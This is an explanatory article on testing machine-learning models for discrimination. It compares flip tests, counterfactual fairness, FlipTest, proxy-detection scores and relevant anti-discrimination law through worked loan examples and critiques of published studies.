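| 21–40 | medium, low | approved, refused | refused, refused | approved, refused |
| 41–50 | low, low | refused, refused | refused, refused | refused, refused |
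| **Decisions that change** | | 20 in A and 20 in B: 40% | none: 0% | 30 in A and 30 in B: 60% |
| **Flip rate** | | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The bank sees only three income levels, so it cannot tell whether a high-income member of A ranks 5th or 15th. It can still calculate the chance of each, and the expected number of changed decisions is the same.

Rule 1 does not use the group, but it refuses 20 members of B who would have had a medium income, and therefore a loan, if they had been in A. Rule 2 uses the group in a way that exactly cancels its effect on income. It approves the 20 highest-ranked people in each group, so nobody's decision would change if their group did. Rule 3 uses the group directly, which adds to the effect of income.

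The three percentages equal the group gaps of 40, 0 and 60 points. Each rule approves everyone above a cut-off rank in each group, so when people keep their ranks, decisions change only for those between the two groups' cut-offs.

A different causal model gives different numbers. The gap in incomes might not come from group membership. For example, the bank's advertising may have reached richer people in A than in B. Changing someone's group would then not change their income, and the results would equal the flip rates. Or group might affect income so unpredictably that a person's income rank in one group is unrelated to their rank in the other.

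| Assumed causal model | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group does not affect income | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Group shifts income, and people keep their ranks | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Group affects income, and ranks in the two groups are unrelated | 56% | 48% | 68% |

The last row gives averages. Rule 2 approves 40 percent of each group, so each of its 40 approved applicants would have a 60 percent chance of refusal in the other group, or 24 changes on average. Each of the 60 refused applicants would have a 40 percent chance of approval, which also gives 24 changes. The gains and losses balance, so a test of average effects would find no effect. Kusner and colleagues argue for judging fairness person by person partly because a rule with no average effect could still strongly favour half the population and strongly harm the other half.

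All three causal models fit the bank's data equally well. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not show which set is right. They recommend treating any model as provisional. A developer who is unsure which of several models is right can also try to satisfy counterfactual fairness approximately in all of them.

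Whether Rule 1 is fair also depends on one's values. It approves exactly the people who would repay, and many lenders would call that fair. Kusner and colleagues reject such a rule if group membership affects repayment, because it carries past disadvantage into new decisions. But they also mention "path-specific" versions of their criterion that permit some of the attribute's effects to influence a decision. If a regulator accepted any effect that passes through income, only direct use of group membership would count against a rule, and the results for the three loan rules would again equal their flip rates.

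### Discriminative risk and the law school data

Bian calls discriminative risk, the flip rate on a set of real records, a "model-free analogue" of causal definitions such as counterfactual fairness. Bian lists three differences:

- Discriminative risk needs no causal model, so the tester cannot get the causal model wrong.
- The other features stay fixed, whereas in a counterfactual calculation they may change with the attribute.
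- The perturbation is random, whereas counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction for every possible value of the attribute.

With two groups, the third difference mostly disappears, because the sensitive attribute can change to only one other value. The second difference matters most for the loan rules, because a person's group may affect their income.

Bian compared the two ideas on a law school example from Kusner and colleagues. The data cover 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, and the task is to predict a student's average grade in the first year. Kusner and colleagues built four models. In their causal model, race, sex and the student's unobserved knowledge all affect the entrance exam score, college grades and first-year grades.

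| Model | Predicts from | Prediction error | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | exam score, college grades, race, sex | 0.873 | No |
| Unaware | exam score, college grades | 0.894 | No, but closer |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 | Yes |
| Fair Add | the parts of the exam score and grades that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 | Yes |

The error is the root-mean-square error, and the last column holds only if the assumed causal models are right. The two fair models were slightly less accurate. The other two were unfair with respect to race but almost counterfactually fair with respect to sex, because sex had little effect on exam scores or grades in the fitted model.

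Bian found that discriminative risk was zero or close to zero for Unaware, Fair K and Fair Add, and suggests that this measure can "somehow reflect" counterfactual fairness. This is weak evidence, because any model that doesn't use race or sex as an input would score zero. Unaware is such a model, and Kusner and colleagues include it as an unfair baseline, although Bian counts it among the models meant to be counterfactually fair.

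For Fair Add, the score depends on where in the calculation the tester changes the sensitive attribute. The model first calculates how far each student's grades are above or below what race and sex predict, then bases its prediction only on that difference. Suppose the average college grade is 3.4 in one group and 3.1 in another. A student in the first group with a grade of 3.3 is 0.1 below average. If the tester changes the group, leaves the grade at 3.3 and repeats the whole calculation, the student is 0.2 above average and the prediction changes. If the tester changes the group but keeps the original −0.1 as a fixed input, the prediction stays the same.

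Rule 2 has the same structure. It is perfectly counterfactually fair if people keep their ranks, yet its discriminative risk is 30 percent. A model may have to use the sensitive attribute to correct for that attribute's effects on other inputs, and a flip test counts this correction as sensitivity. Conversely, Rule 1 has a discriminative risk of zero, but 40 percent of its decisions change in the counterfactual calculation. Bian's result therefore reflects how those models take their inputs and may not hold for others.

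### FlipTest: matching people across groups

Some methods avoid both the causal model and the assumption that other features stay the same. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, compare each person with a similar member of the other group. To test for sex discrimination, the tool pairs every woman with a man and compares the model's decisions about the two. The pairing minimizes the average cost

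(1/n) × Σ c(x_i, f(x_i))

where x_i is a woman's record, f(x_i) is her counterpart's, and c measures how different they are. Black and colleagues add up the differences in all the features and square the total. Mathematicians call such a pairing an optimal transport map.

If the groups are the same size, the pairing uses each man exactly once. The counterparts therefore have the same mix of incomes as the men, even if the women earn less. A woman whose income is typical for women tends to get a counterpart whose income is typical for men.

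We can score low, medium and high incomes as 1, 2 and 3 and pair each member of B with a member of A. The pairing with the smallest total difference in scores matches 10 high-income members of B with high-income members of A, 10 medium-income members with high-income ones, 20 low-income members with medium-income ones, and the other 10 low-income members with low-income ones. Thirty pairs differ by one level, so the total difference is 30. These are the same comparisons as in the causal model where people keep their ranks, so the decisions differ for 40, 0 and 60 percent of B under the three rules.

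This agreement depends on how we measure distance. We could instead give the 10 medium-income members of B medium-income counterparts. Ten low-income members would then need high-income counterparts, two levels away. The squared differences for this pairing add up to 50. The plain differences add up to 30, the same as for the first pairing, so with plain differences FlipTest could return either one. Under Rule 2, the second pairing has 10 approved members of B with refused counterparts and 10 refused members with approved counterparts. A tester who uses FlipTest doesn't have to write down causal equations, but her measure of distance can affect the answer just as much.

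Black and colleagues define the flipset as the people who receive a different decision from their counterparts. They divide it into a positive part, people who got a favourable decision when their counterpart did not, and a negative part, people for whom the reverse is true. They prove that the two parts are equal in size exactly when demographic parity holds. If both are large, the model may be treating subgroups unfairly even when the overall rates match.

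They demonstrated this with a hiring model trained to equalize hiring rates on invented data about work experience and hair length. It hired 27 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Among 10,000 women, FlipTest found 1,215 whom the model hired while rejecting their male counterparts, and 715 whom it rejected while hiring their male counterparts. The first group tended to have much longer hair, while the second had shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. The model was using hair length as a proxy for sex to even out the hiring rates. Comparing those rates would not reveal this, and a flip test would also have missed it because sex was not an input.

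In another test, the researchers deliberately made a model for predicting involvement in violent crime in Chicago rely heavily on narcotics arrests, which correlate with race. FlipTest found 1,290 Black people whom the model marked as high risk while marking their white counterparts as low risk, and only 4 for whom the reverse was true. Narcotics arrests were the feature that differed most consistently within these pairs. This is good evidence that the method can find a proxy, because the researchers already knew that the model relied on one.

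Exact pairing is slow for large data sets and unstable for small ones, so Black and colleagues approximate it with two neural networks. One generates a counterpart for each person, and the other is trained to distinguish the generated people from real members of the second group. The approximation adds some error. In the hiring example, the sizes of the two flipsets would have differed by about 300 women under exact pairing, matching the 3-point gap in hiring rates, but the reported difference is 500. When they paired two samples from identical populations and tested a very complex classifier, each flipset contained about 3 percent of the data, though both should have been nearly empty.

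Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with the causal model for the law school data. They trained a classifier to predict whether a student would finish in the top or bottom half of the class. The prediction changed from bottom to top for 811 Black applicants under the causal model and 835 under FlipTest, and neither method found a change in the other direction. Black and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical, but the applicants FlipTest identified tended to have higher exam scores and grades. Similar totals do not show that the two methods identified the same people, and nobody knows whether the causal model was correct.

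Maughan and colleagues write that demonstrating counterfactual fairness generally requires causal information, and they describe FlipTest as an exception. Black and colleagues more cautiously present a flipset as a starting point for investigation, without claiming that it shows a causal link between the attribute and the decision. They add that this can be an advantage in court, because US law on disparate impact and UK law on indirect discrimination do not require such a link.

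### Amazon's counterfactual fliptest

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has a measure with a similar name in SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking models for bias. According to AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)*, the software takes each member of a disfavoured group and finds their nearest neighbours, the most similar people, in the favoured group. The score is

FT = (F+ − F−) / n_d

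F+ is the number of people in the disfavoured group who got an unfavourable decision while their neighbours got a favourable one. F− is the number for whom the reverse is true, and n_d is the size of the disfavoured group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means more people in the group fared worse than their neighbours than fared better. The signs can be confusing because Amazon's F+ corresponds to the negative flipset in FlipTest.

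The measure compares decisions about real people, much as Ruggieri and Turini's nearest-neighbour method does. Despite its name, it does not flip anything in their records or use a causal model. Every member of B has neighbours in A with exactly the same income, so if we treat B as the disfavoured group, the scores are 0 for Rule 1, −10/50 = −0.2 for Rule 2 and 0.2 for Rule 3. FlipTest compares most members of B with richer members of A and finds the largest difference under Rule 3, a smaller one under Rule 1 and none under Rule 2.

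A score of zero does not mean similar people got the same decisions, because gains and losses cancel. The measure also depends on finding close matches. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* illustrates the measure with two age groups "matched closely on all features", but real data may contain no such pairs. If the nearest member of group A has a much higher income, a difference in decisions may come from income rather than group membership.

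Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS's *Clarify availability change* announces no plans for new features. It advises customers to calculate the bias measures themselves with open-source software, using counts of predictions and outcomes in each group. Those counts are not enough for the fliptest, which also needs each person's features to find neighbours.

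### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal machinery adds little. They offer two proofs.

The first starts from a counterfactually fair model that predicts from background factors. If these factors are independent of the sensitive attribute, they have the same distribution in every group, and so do the model's predictions. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity.

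The second proof derives counterfactual fairness from demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter take any model that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as an estimate of the person's background factors. A new model then returns that estimate. For Rule 2, this would mean saying that each applicant has a hidden quality, "approved" or "refused", that matches the bank's decision. Forty percent of each group have the "approved" quality, so it is independent of group. If changing someone's group does not change this quality, the decision stays the same and the rule is counterfactually fair.

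Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that calling a quantity a background factor does not make it one. Silva was one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness. His counterexample gives each person two possible scores, X₀ as a member of group 0 and X₁ as a member of group 1. Each follows a bell curve, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and the correlation between them is ρ. The model predicts

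Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

which is how far a person is above or below their own group's average, in standard deviations. These predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

Whether the model is counterfactually fair depends on ρ. If ρ is 1, everyone would keep the same position relative to the average if they were in the other group, and the prediction would not change. If ρ is 0, someone far above their own group's average could be anywhere relative to the other group's average. Each person has only one of the two scores, so nobody can estimate ρ from the data. The loan example has the same problem. Rule 2 satisfies demographic parity whichever causal model is right, but the share of decisions that would change is 0 percent if people keep their ranks and 48 percent if the ranks are unrelated.

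Silva accepts the first proof for simple causal models but not in general. A counterfactually fair model may use features that differ between groups, as long as the attribute does not cause the difference. For example, if group does not affect income, Rule 1 is counterfactually fair but still has a 40-point gap. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also notes that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fairness between groups.

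Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity may not imply counterfactual fairness for a fixed causal model. Their second proof applies when the developer may choose any causal model. Silva is right that this does not make the two definitions equivalent. But it does mean that such a developer could present any predictive model that satisfies demographic parity as counterfactually fair, so an auditor needs to know why the developer chose the causal model.

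Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simpler methods on data about law schools, healthcare and loans. Two of the simple methods did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of them rescales each group's scores to a common average and spread, much like the formula in Silva's counterexample. It keeps the order of people within each group, which they consider important for trust. The causal algorithms often changed that order.

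Silva objects to part of this comparison. One of the three algorithms should have used only variables that the attribute does not affect. Rosenblatt and Witter write that such variables almost never exist in practice, so they used every feature except the attribute itself. Those features make it the Unaware model, which Kusner and colleagues had called unfair, so its poor results are not evidence against Kusner and colleagues' method.

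### Does it make sense to suppose that a person had another race?

The calculations so far assume that we can imagine changing a person's race or sex and work out the consequences. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu dispute this. They argue that a person's neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others are part of what it means to belong to a race or sex in a particular society, rather than effects of an isolated trait. If so, a causal diagram with an arrow from race to neighbourhood would treat part of race as an effect of race. It would also be unclear what remains of "the same person" after the change.

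Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise a related problem in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. To say how a model would have treated a person had that person been of another race, someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world. Rosenblatt and Witter cite them to conclude that counterfactual fairness may require an "incoherent theory" of social categories, because some categories may not permit this kind of change.

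Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make all of them together. They point to experiments that randomize the names on job applications and so change one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it. They also argue that we can call unfairness real only because there are plausible causal chains from race to people's outcomes.

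The name experiments support this reply only for narrow changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment shows that an applicant's perceived race can influence an employer. It doesn't show what career the applicant would have had after a lifetime of different treatment, which is a much harder question and the one that matters in the loan example.

A tester can partly answer the objection by specifying the change. "What would this woman earn if employers had taken her for a member of A for the past ten years?" is clearer than "What if she were a member of A?" But a change that began with her schooling could lead to a different income, and perhaps a different loan decision. The tester would still have to decide which counterfactual income matters for fairness.

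Anyone can still run a flip test despite this objection, because editing a field in a record is a well-defined action. The objection limits what the tester can conclude. She can report that the bank's model responds to the field marked "race", but the edit alone does not show how the model would have treated the same person if they had been of another race.

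## How can a model score zero and still disadvantage a group?

A lender can make any model pass a flip test by deleting the group column from its inputs and retraining it. Changing that column then has no effect on the model's output, so the flip rate, the influence of group on decisions and the derivative of the score with respect to group are all zero, and shuffling the column does not change accuracy. These results hold no matter how the model uses postcodes, incomes or any other proxy for group.

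Rule 1 has a flip rate of zero and a group gap of 40 points, but it approves everyone who would repay. Deleting the group column can also leave the decisions of a much worse rule almost unchanged. Suppose the bank wants to keep using Rule 3, which approves medium-income applicants only if they belong to A, but may no longer ask about group. At every income level, 90 percent of A live in the north of the city and 90 percent of B live in the south, so the bank approves medium-income applicants only if they have a northern postcode.

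| | Flip rate | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Group gap | Repayers approved, A | Repayers approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0% | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| Rule 3 | 30% | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 40 of 40 | 10 of 20 |
| Postcode rule | 0% | 76% | 22% | 54 points | 38 of 40 | 11 of 20 |

Switching to postcodes lowers the flip rate from 30 percent to zero but narrows the group gap by only 6 points. The bank still refuses 9 of the 20 creditworthy members of B, compared with 2 of the 40 in A. A flip test cannot distinguish this rule from Rule 1.

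Bian writes that a discriminative risk of zero is necessary but not sufficient for calling a model "purely fair", because undetected discrimination may remain. The test can miss discrimination that occurs through proxies, and a small test set may include nobody whose decision would flip. Artificial test records may also be distinguishable from real ones, so a low score on them may not hold for real records.

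### How large can the gap be?

The gap of a model that does not use group is limited by how well its inputs predict group. To see why, we can use the model's own decisions to guess who belongs where, by guessing A for everyone it approves and B for everyone it refuses. If the approval rates are r_A and r_B, the guess is right for a share r_A of group A and a share 1 − r_B of group B. The average of the two is (1 + group gap)/2. If the best possible guess from the same inputs has an average accuracy of q, then

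group gap ≤ 2q − 1.

Someone who knows only the applicants' incomes can guess their group with 70 percent accuracy, so no rule based on income alone can have a gap above 40 points. Rule 1 reaches that limit. Adding postcodes raises the accuracy to 90 percent and the limit to 80 points.

An auditor can estimate q by training a second model to predict group membership, as Maughan and colleagues do for their weighted derivative. High accuracy shows a large gap is possible, though the lender's model may not have one. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because a better method might find a pattern the auditor's model missed.

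### The Themis theorem

Galhotra and colleagues prove that a model's group discrimination score, the largest difference between any two groups' approval rates, never exceeds its causal discrimination score. A causal score of zero would therefore guarantee a group score of zero, which seems to rule out these examples.

The theorem is correct, but both scores count every possible input once, so each combination of the other features occurs equally often in every group. Every input in A can therefore be paired with an input in B that differs only in group. If the approval rate is 20 points higher in A, the decisions must differ in at least 20 percent of these pairs, but real applicants do not come in such pairs.

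| | Group gap over the six possible inputs | Causal discrimination score | Group gap among the 100 applicants | Flip rate among the 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 0% | 40 points against B | 0% |
| Rule 2 | 33 points against A | 33% | 0 | 30% |
| Rule 3 | 33 points against B | 33% | 60 points against B | 30% |

Over the six possible inputs, high, medium and low incomes are equally common in both groups, so Rule 1 approves two thirds of each. Among the real applicants, more members of A have high or medium incomes, so the group gap exceeds the flip rate under both Rule 1 and Rule 3. In Zhang and Sun's neural network for the census data, the group gap for sex was also larger than the flip rate, by more than a factor of two.

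We can see what the theorem leaves out by splitting the gap into two parts:

group gap = (A's approval rate − A's approval rate if relabelled B) + (A's approval rate if relabelled B − B's approval rate)

The first part is the effect of the label on members of A, and it cannot exceed the share of them whose decision flips. The second part compares the two groups under the treatment that B receives, so it comes entirely from differences in their other features. Rule 1's gap is 0 + 40, Rule 2's is −40 + 40 and Rule 3's is 40 + 20. If the groups had the same mix of other features, the second part would be zero and the theorem would hold for real people too. (Relabelling B as A instead would divide the gap differently, but the total would be the same.)

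Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the problem with proxies using loan software that considers only income and savings. Older people in their example tend to have more of both, so the software lends to a larger share of older applicants even though it doesn't consider age. They argue that companies should also measure apparent discrimination, on inputs like those of their own customers. So a tester who knows only that a bank's flip rate is zero cannot use the theorem to conclude that the bank approves different groups of customers at equal rates.

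### Disturbing the other features

A tester can look for proxies by perturbing the other columns one at a time and recording how the gap between groups changes. To measure that gap, the tester needs a record of each person's group, even if the model doesn't take it as an input.

Shuffling the postcodes in the postcode rule gives every medium-income applicant a 50 percent chance of approval. The average approval rates become 60 percent in A and 30 percent in B, so the gap falls from 54 to 30 points. Shuffling incomes instead lowers the gap to 24 points. The test shows that income contributes more to the gap than postcode does, but it doesn't show whether using either is acceptable. A lender can defend using income much more easily than using postcode.

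Little and colleagues retrain the model after each change. For feature j, they define two scores:

permutation score = bias after shuffling j and retraining − original bias

occlusion score = bias after removing j and retraining − original bias

Bias can be the group gap or any other fairness measure where higher values are worse. A negative score means that the feature makes the model less fair, because perturbing the feature reduces the bias.

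Retraining can reverse the result. Suppose the bank trains the most accurate model it can from income and postcode. Income predicts repayment perfectly, so the bank ends up with Rule 1. If the bank removes income and retrains, the model can use only postcode. In the north, 38 of 50 applicants would repay, compared with 22 of 50 in the south. The new model therefore approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which doubles the gap to 80 points.

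| Feature disturbed | Postcode rule, not retrained | Rule 1, not retrained | Rule 1, removed and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −30 points | −40 points | +40 points |
| Postcode | −24 points | 0 | 0 |

Income accounts for all of Rule 1's gap without retraining, but appears to make the bank fairer with retraining because the available substitute is worse.

Little and colleagues first tested their scores on 1,000 invented people with ten features. Five features determined the outcome, and two of those five also had higher averages in the protected group. In a random forest, both scores were strongly negative for these two features, as they should be. The researchers then computed occlusion scores on real data, with sex as the protected attribute. On the census data, the feature that most harmed fairness was being listed as a husband. Weekly working hours also harmed fairness, but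 removing them would make the model less accurate. On the German credit data, the loan's length and amount helped accuracy without harming fairness.

The simulation is good evidence that the scores can detect a proxy when the researchers know where it is. The husband result is a weaker check because "husband" almost always means the person is male.

In an earlier study, *Explainable AI for Fair Sepsis Mortality Predictive Model*, Chang, Wang and Yang (2024) disturbed features without retraining to compare two models that predicted deaths among 9,349 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The first was an ordinary logistic regression. For the second, they adjusted its coefficients to make error rates more similar for white and non-white patients. Their measure of disparity fell from 0.068 to 0.008, while accuracy fell from 67.5 to 63.7 percent. The coefficient for race was very close to zero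 in the first model and changed little in the second, so flipping race would have barely changed the predictions of either. The improvement came mainly from the other features.

To find out which features mattered for fairness, Chang and colleagues shuffled each one 100 times and recalculated the difference in disparity between the two models. They treated a larger remaining difference as a sign that the feature contributed more. By this measure, body temperature and a score for organ failure mattered most, and the best predictors of death mattered least.

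The paper's results give little support to its conclusion that features important for prediction contribute least to fairness, and suggest almost the opposite. Before any shuffling, the fairer model's disparity was 0.060 lower than the other model's. Shuffling temperature left this gap above 0.06, so the improvement did not depend on that feature. Shuffling the best predictors reduced the gap to less than 0.03.

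### When proxies hide one another

Disturbing one feature at a time can miss a proxy that has a substitute. Suppose the bank also records each applicant's telephone area, which always matches the postcode, and approves medium-income applicants if either indicates the north. Shuffling only the postcodes lowers the gap from 54 to 47 points, because most of A's medium-income members still qualify through their telephone area. Shuffling only the telephone areas does the same. Each proxy seems to contribute 7 points, but shuffling them together, so that they still match, lowers the gap by 24 points.

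Retraining can hide proxies completely. If the bank deletes the postcode and retrains, the new model can get the same information from the telephone area. The gap between groups then stays the same, so the postcode's occlusion score is zero. The telephone area also scores zero, because a model retrained without it can use the postcode. A developer who trusted these scores might keep both features.

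Little and colleagues acknowledge that their permutation score may miss a feature's contribution when the feature correlates with both the protected attribute and other features. They suggest shuffling related features together if the tester knows which are related. A tester who doesn't know would have 45 possible pairs to consider with ten features, and 4,560 with the 96 columns in their census data, before counting larger sets.

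The simulation does not test this problem well because its two harmful features are only weakly correlated. They are related only through group membership, and I calculate a correlation of about 0.14 from the simulation's settings.

 

Minipatch learning, the faster method used for the real data, partly avoids this problem. It trains 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the features, so many models include one proxy without its substitute. A feature's occlusion score is the average bias of the models trained without it, minus the average bias of all the models.

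Suppose a bank's data list income in two identical columns, nothing else predicts repayment, and any model with either column has a gap of 40 points. About 36 percent of the small models receive at least one of the columns, so the average gap is 14.4 points. Among models without the first column, 20 percent receive the second, so their average gap is 8 points. Each column therefore scores 8 − 14.4 = −6.4, whereas ordinary occlusion would give it zero. With ten identical columns, each would score only about −1. These scores also describe the small models, which may use the features differently from the model the bank runs.

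### Showing the scores to decision-makers

A bias score might help someone who has to decide whether to follow a model's advice. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who were not legal experts (12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 white men and 12 white women). Every participant made some parole decisions unassisted, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's racial bias. The order of these conditions varied.

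The chart showed the system's overall bias and a bar for each feature's contribution to it. Daish and colleagues describe how to calculate a feature's contribution by shuffling the feature and subtracting the average new bias from the original. But in the experiment they generated the bias figures at random, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time. The study therefore tested how people respond to a chart, not whether the scores are accurate.

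The candidates' profiles came from the COMPAS data. Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history to all four combinations of race and sex, so the groups had the same histories and reoffending rates. They measured the absolute difference in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women.

| | Unassisted | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
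| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Average gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced bias compared with unassisted decisions. But the difference in the number of decisions between conditions could alone explain the result. An unassisted participant judged only four candidates of each race. Someone with a 60 percent chance of being right about each candidate would have an average accuracy gap of 27 points between the two groups, because chance rarely produces the same number of correct answers in both. The last condition had 16 candidates of each race,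 which reduces the gap expected by chance to 14 points. The observed gaps, given in the two rows above the last row of the table, were no larger than these.

Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. That is hard to accept, given the size of the gaps expected by chance. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

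The share of parole denials that were correct reportedly rose from 45 percent without assistance to 63 percent with the chart. Exactly half of the candidates had reoffended, so participants who were right 60 percent of the time must have been right in more than half of their denials overall. The 45 percent figure probably comes from averaging each participant's rate, and some participants denied parole to very few people. The drop in usability was statistically significant, and participants were right only 60 percent of the time about which group the bias harmed.

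### Direct and indirect discrimination

The difference between flips and gaps roughly matches the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and a flip test can provide evidence of it. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means that a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A group gap is evidence of the disadvantage, but it doesn't show whether the rule is justified.

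The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits both kinds, including in services offered to the public. A lender can defend a neutral rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Rule 1 would have a stronger defence than the postcode rule because it approves exactly the people who would repay. The postcode rule would not have a strong defence because Rule 1 is more accurate and has a smaller gap.

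The US Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in 1971, and Congress added it to employment law in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. An executive order signed on April 23, 2025 aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* explains that the order directs federal agencies to give enforcement a low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Supreme Court decisions that allow disparate-impact claims under housing and age discrimination law still stand.

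Lending rules changed further on July 21, 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s amendment to its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, including when they use neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Rule 1's gap would therefore not be enough for a claim under the amended regulation, but the postcode rule could still be unlawful, despite its flip rate of zero, if the bank chose postcodes to stand in for race.

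The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). An earlier lawsuit in the District of Columbia also seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*.

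## Why is a high score not proof of unfairness?

Rules 2 and 3 both have a flip rate of 30 percent. But Rule 2 closes Rule 1's 40-point gap between groups, while Rule 3 widens it to 60 points.

### Who gains from the attribute?

To tell the two rules apart, a tester can run every record once as A and once as B, and count the two kinds of flip separately:

signed effect = share of people approved only as A − share of people approved only as B

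The table adds a mixed rule, which approves medium-income applicants only if they belong to A, high-income applicants only if they belong to B, and no low-income applicants.

| | Approved only as A | Approved only as B | Flip rate | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30 points in favour of B |
| Rule 3 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30 points in favour of A |
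| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% | 60% | 0 |

The signed effect separates Rules 2 and 3, but it gives the mixed rule the same score as Rule 1, which ignores the group. The mixed rule helps A at one income level and B at another, and the two effects cancel. A model can learn such a pattern if income predicts repayment differently in each group. A tester therefore needs both columns of flips, not just the difference between them.

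Effects can also cancel because of how the tester defines the sign. If she subtracts each person's original decision from their decision after the flip, then under Rule 2, 20 members of A gain a loan and 10 members of B lose one, a net gain of 10 points. If each group had the same number of medium-income applicants, the net change would be zero, although the rule favours B in every case. She can avoid this by always subtracting the decision a person gets as a member of B from the one they get as a member of A, or by reporting each group separately. Under Rule 2, the flip raises the approval rate by 40 points among members of A and lowers it by 20 points among members of B. Rule 3 reverses the signs.

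Splitting the score by group does not distinguish Rule 2 from Rule 3 if the score still ignores the direction of each flip. Bian suggests comparing groups by the absolute difference between their discriminative risks. Under both rules, 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B flip, so the difference is 20 percentage points in each case.

Measures of severity have the same limitation. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) runs one record through every combination of protected attributes and counts how many clearly different scores the model gives it. In a neural network for the census data, with 90 combinations, only about 4 of 2,245 discriminatory inputs reached the maximum of 19 different scores. The count helps a developer decide which cases to examine first, but it does not show which groups get the high scores.

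### Can using the attribute be justified?

In the loan example, everyone with a medium income would repay, so Rule 2 refuses 20 creditworthy people because they belong to A. If medium-income members of A would instead default because of debts the bank cannot see, Rule 2 would approve exactly the 40 people who would repay, 20 in each group. Both the group gap and the equal opportunity gap would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 30 percent because it does not depend on who repays.

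Rule 2 sets a different income threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalizing opportunity can do the same with credit scores. Defenders of such thresholds argue that the same income can reflect more ability in a group that employers have underpaid, so a common threshold would carry past discrimination into new decisions.

Others hold that any direct use of the attribute is wrong, because it judges people by their group instead of their own record. In the original example, a medium-income member of A who would have repaid gets no loan, and matching approval rates don't help that person. Even in the version with hidden debts, a real group would include some people without debts, and the bank would refuse them too. The bank would do better to find out about each applicant's debts. American law takes the stricter view of employment tests, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991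 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. Bian also notes that adjusting a model's outputs separately for each group may compromise individual fairness.

The case for using the attribute is stronger in medicine. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Men have more muscle on average, so the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, the widely used 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives an estimate of about 52 for a woman and 69 for a man. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the estimate stays below 60 for three months, so flipping the patient's sex can change the diagnosis. An equation that ignored sex would tend to miss disease in women or overdiagnose it in men.

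The 2009 version of the equation also used race. It raised the estimate by about 16 percent for Black patients, which could delay their diagnosis or placement on a transplant list. The 2021 version dropped this adjustment. A flip test would have shown that the 2009 equation was sensitive to both sex and race. To decide which to keep, doctors needed evidence about why the groups differed and what happened to patients as a result. Even sex is only a rough substitute for muscle mass, so the estimate can be wrong for a very muscular woman.

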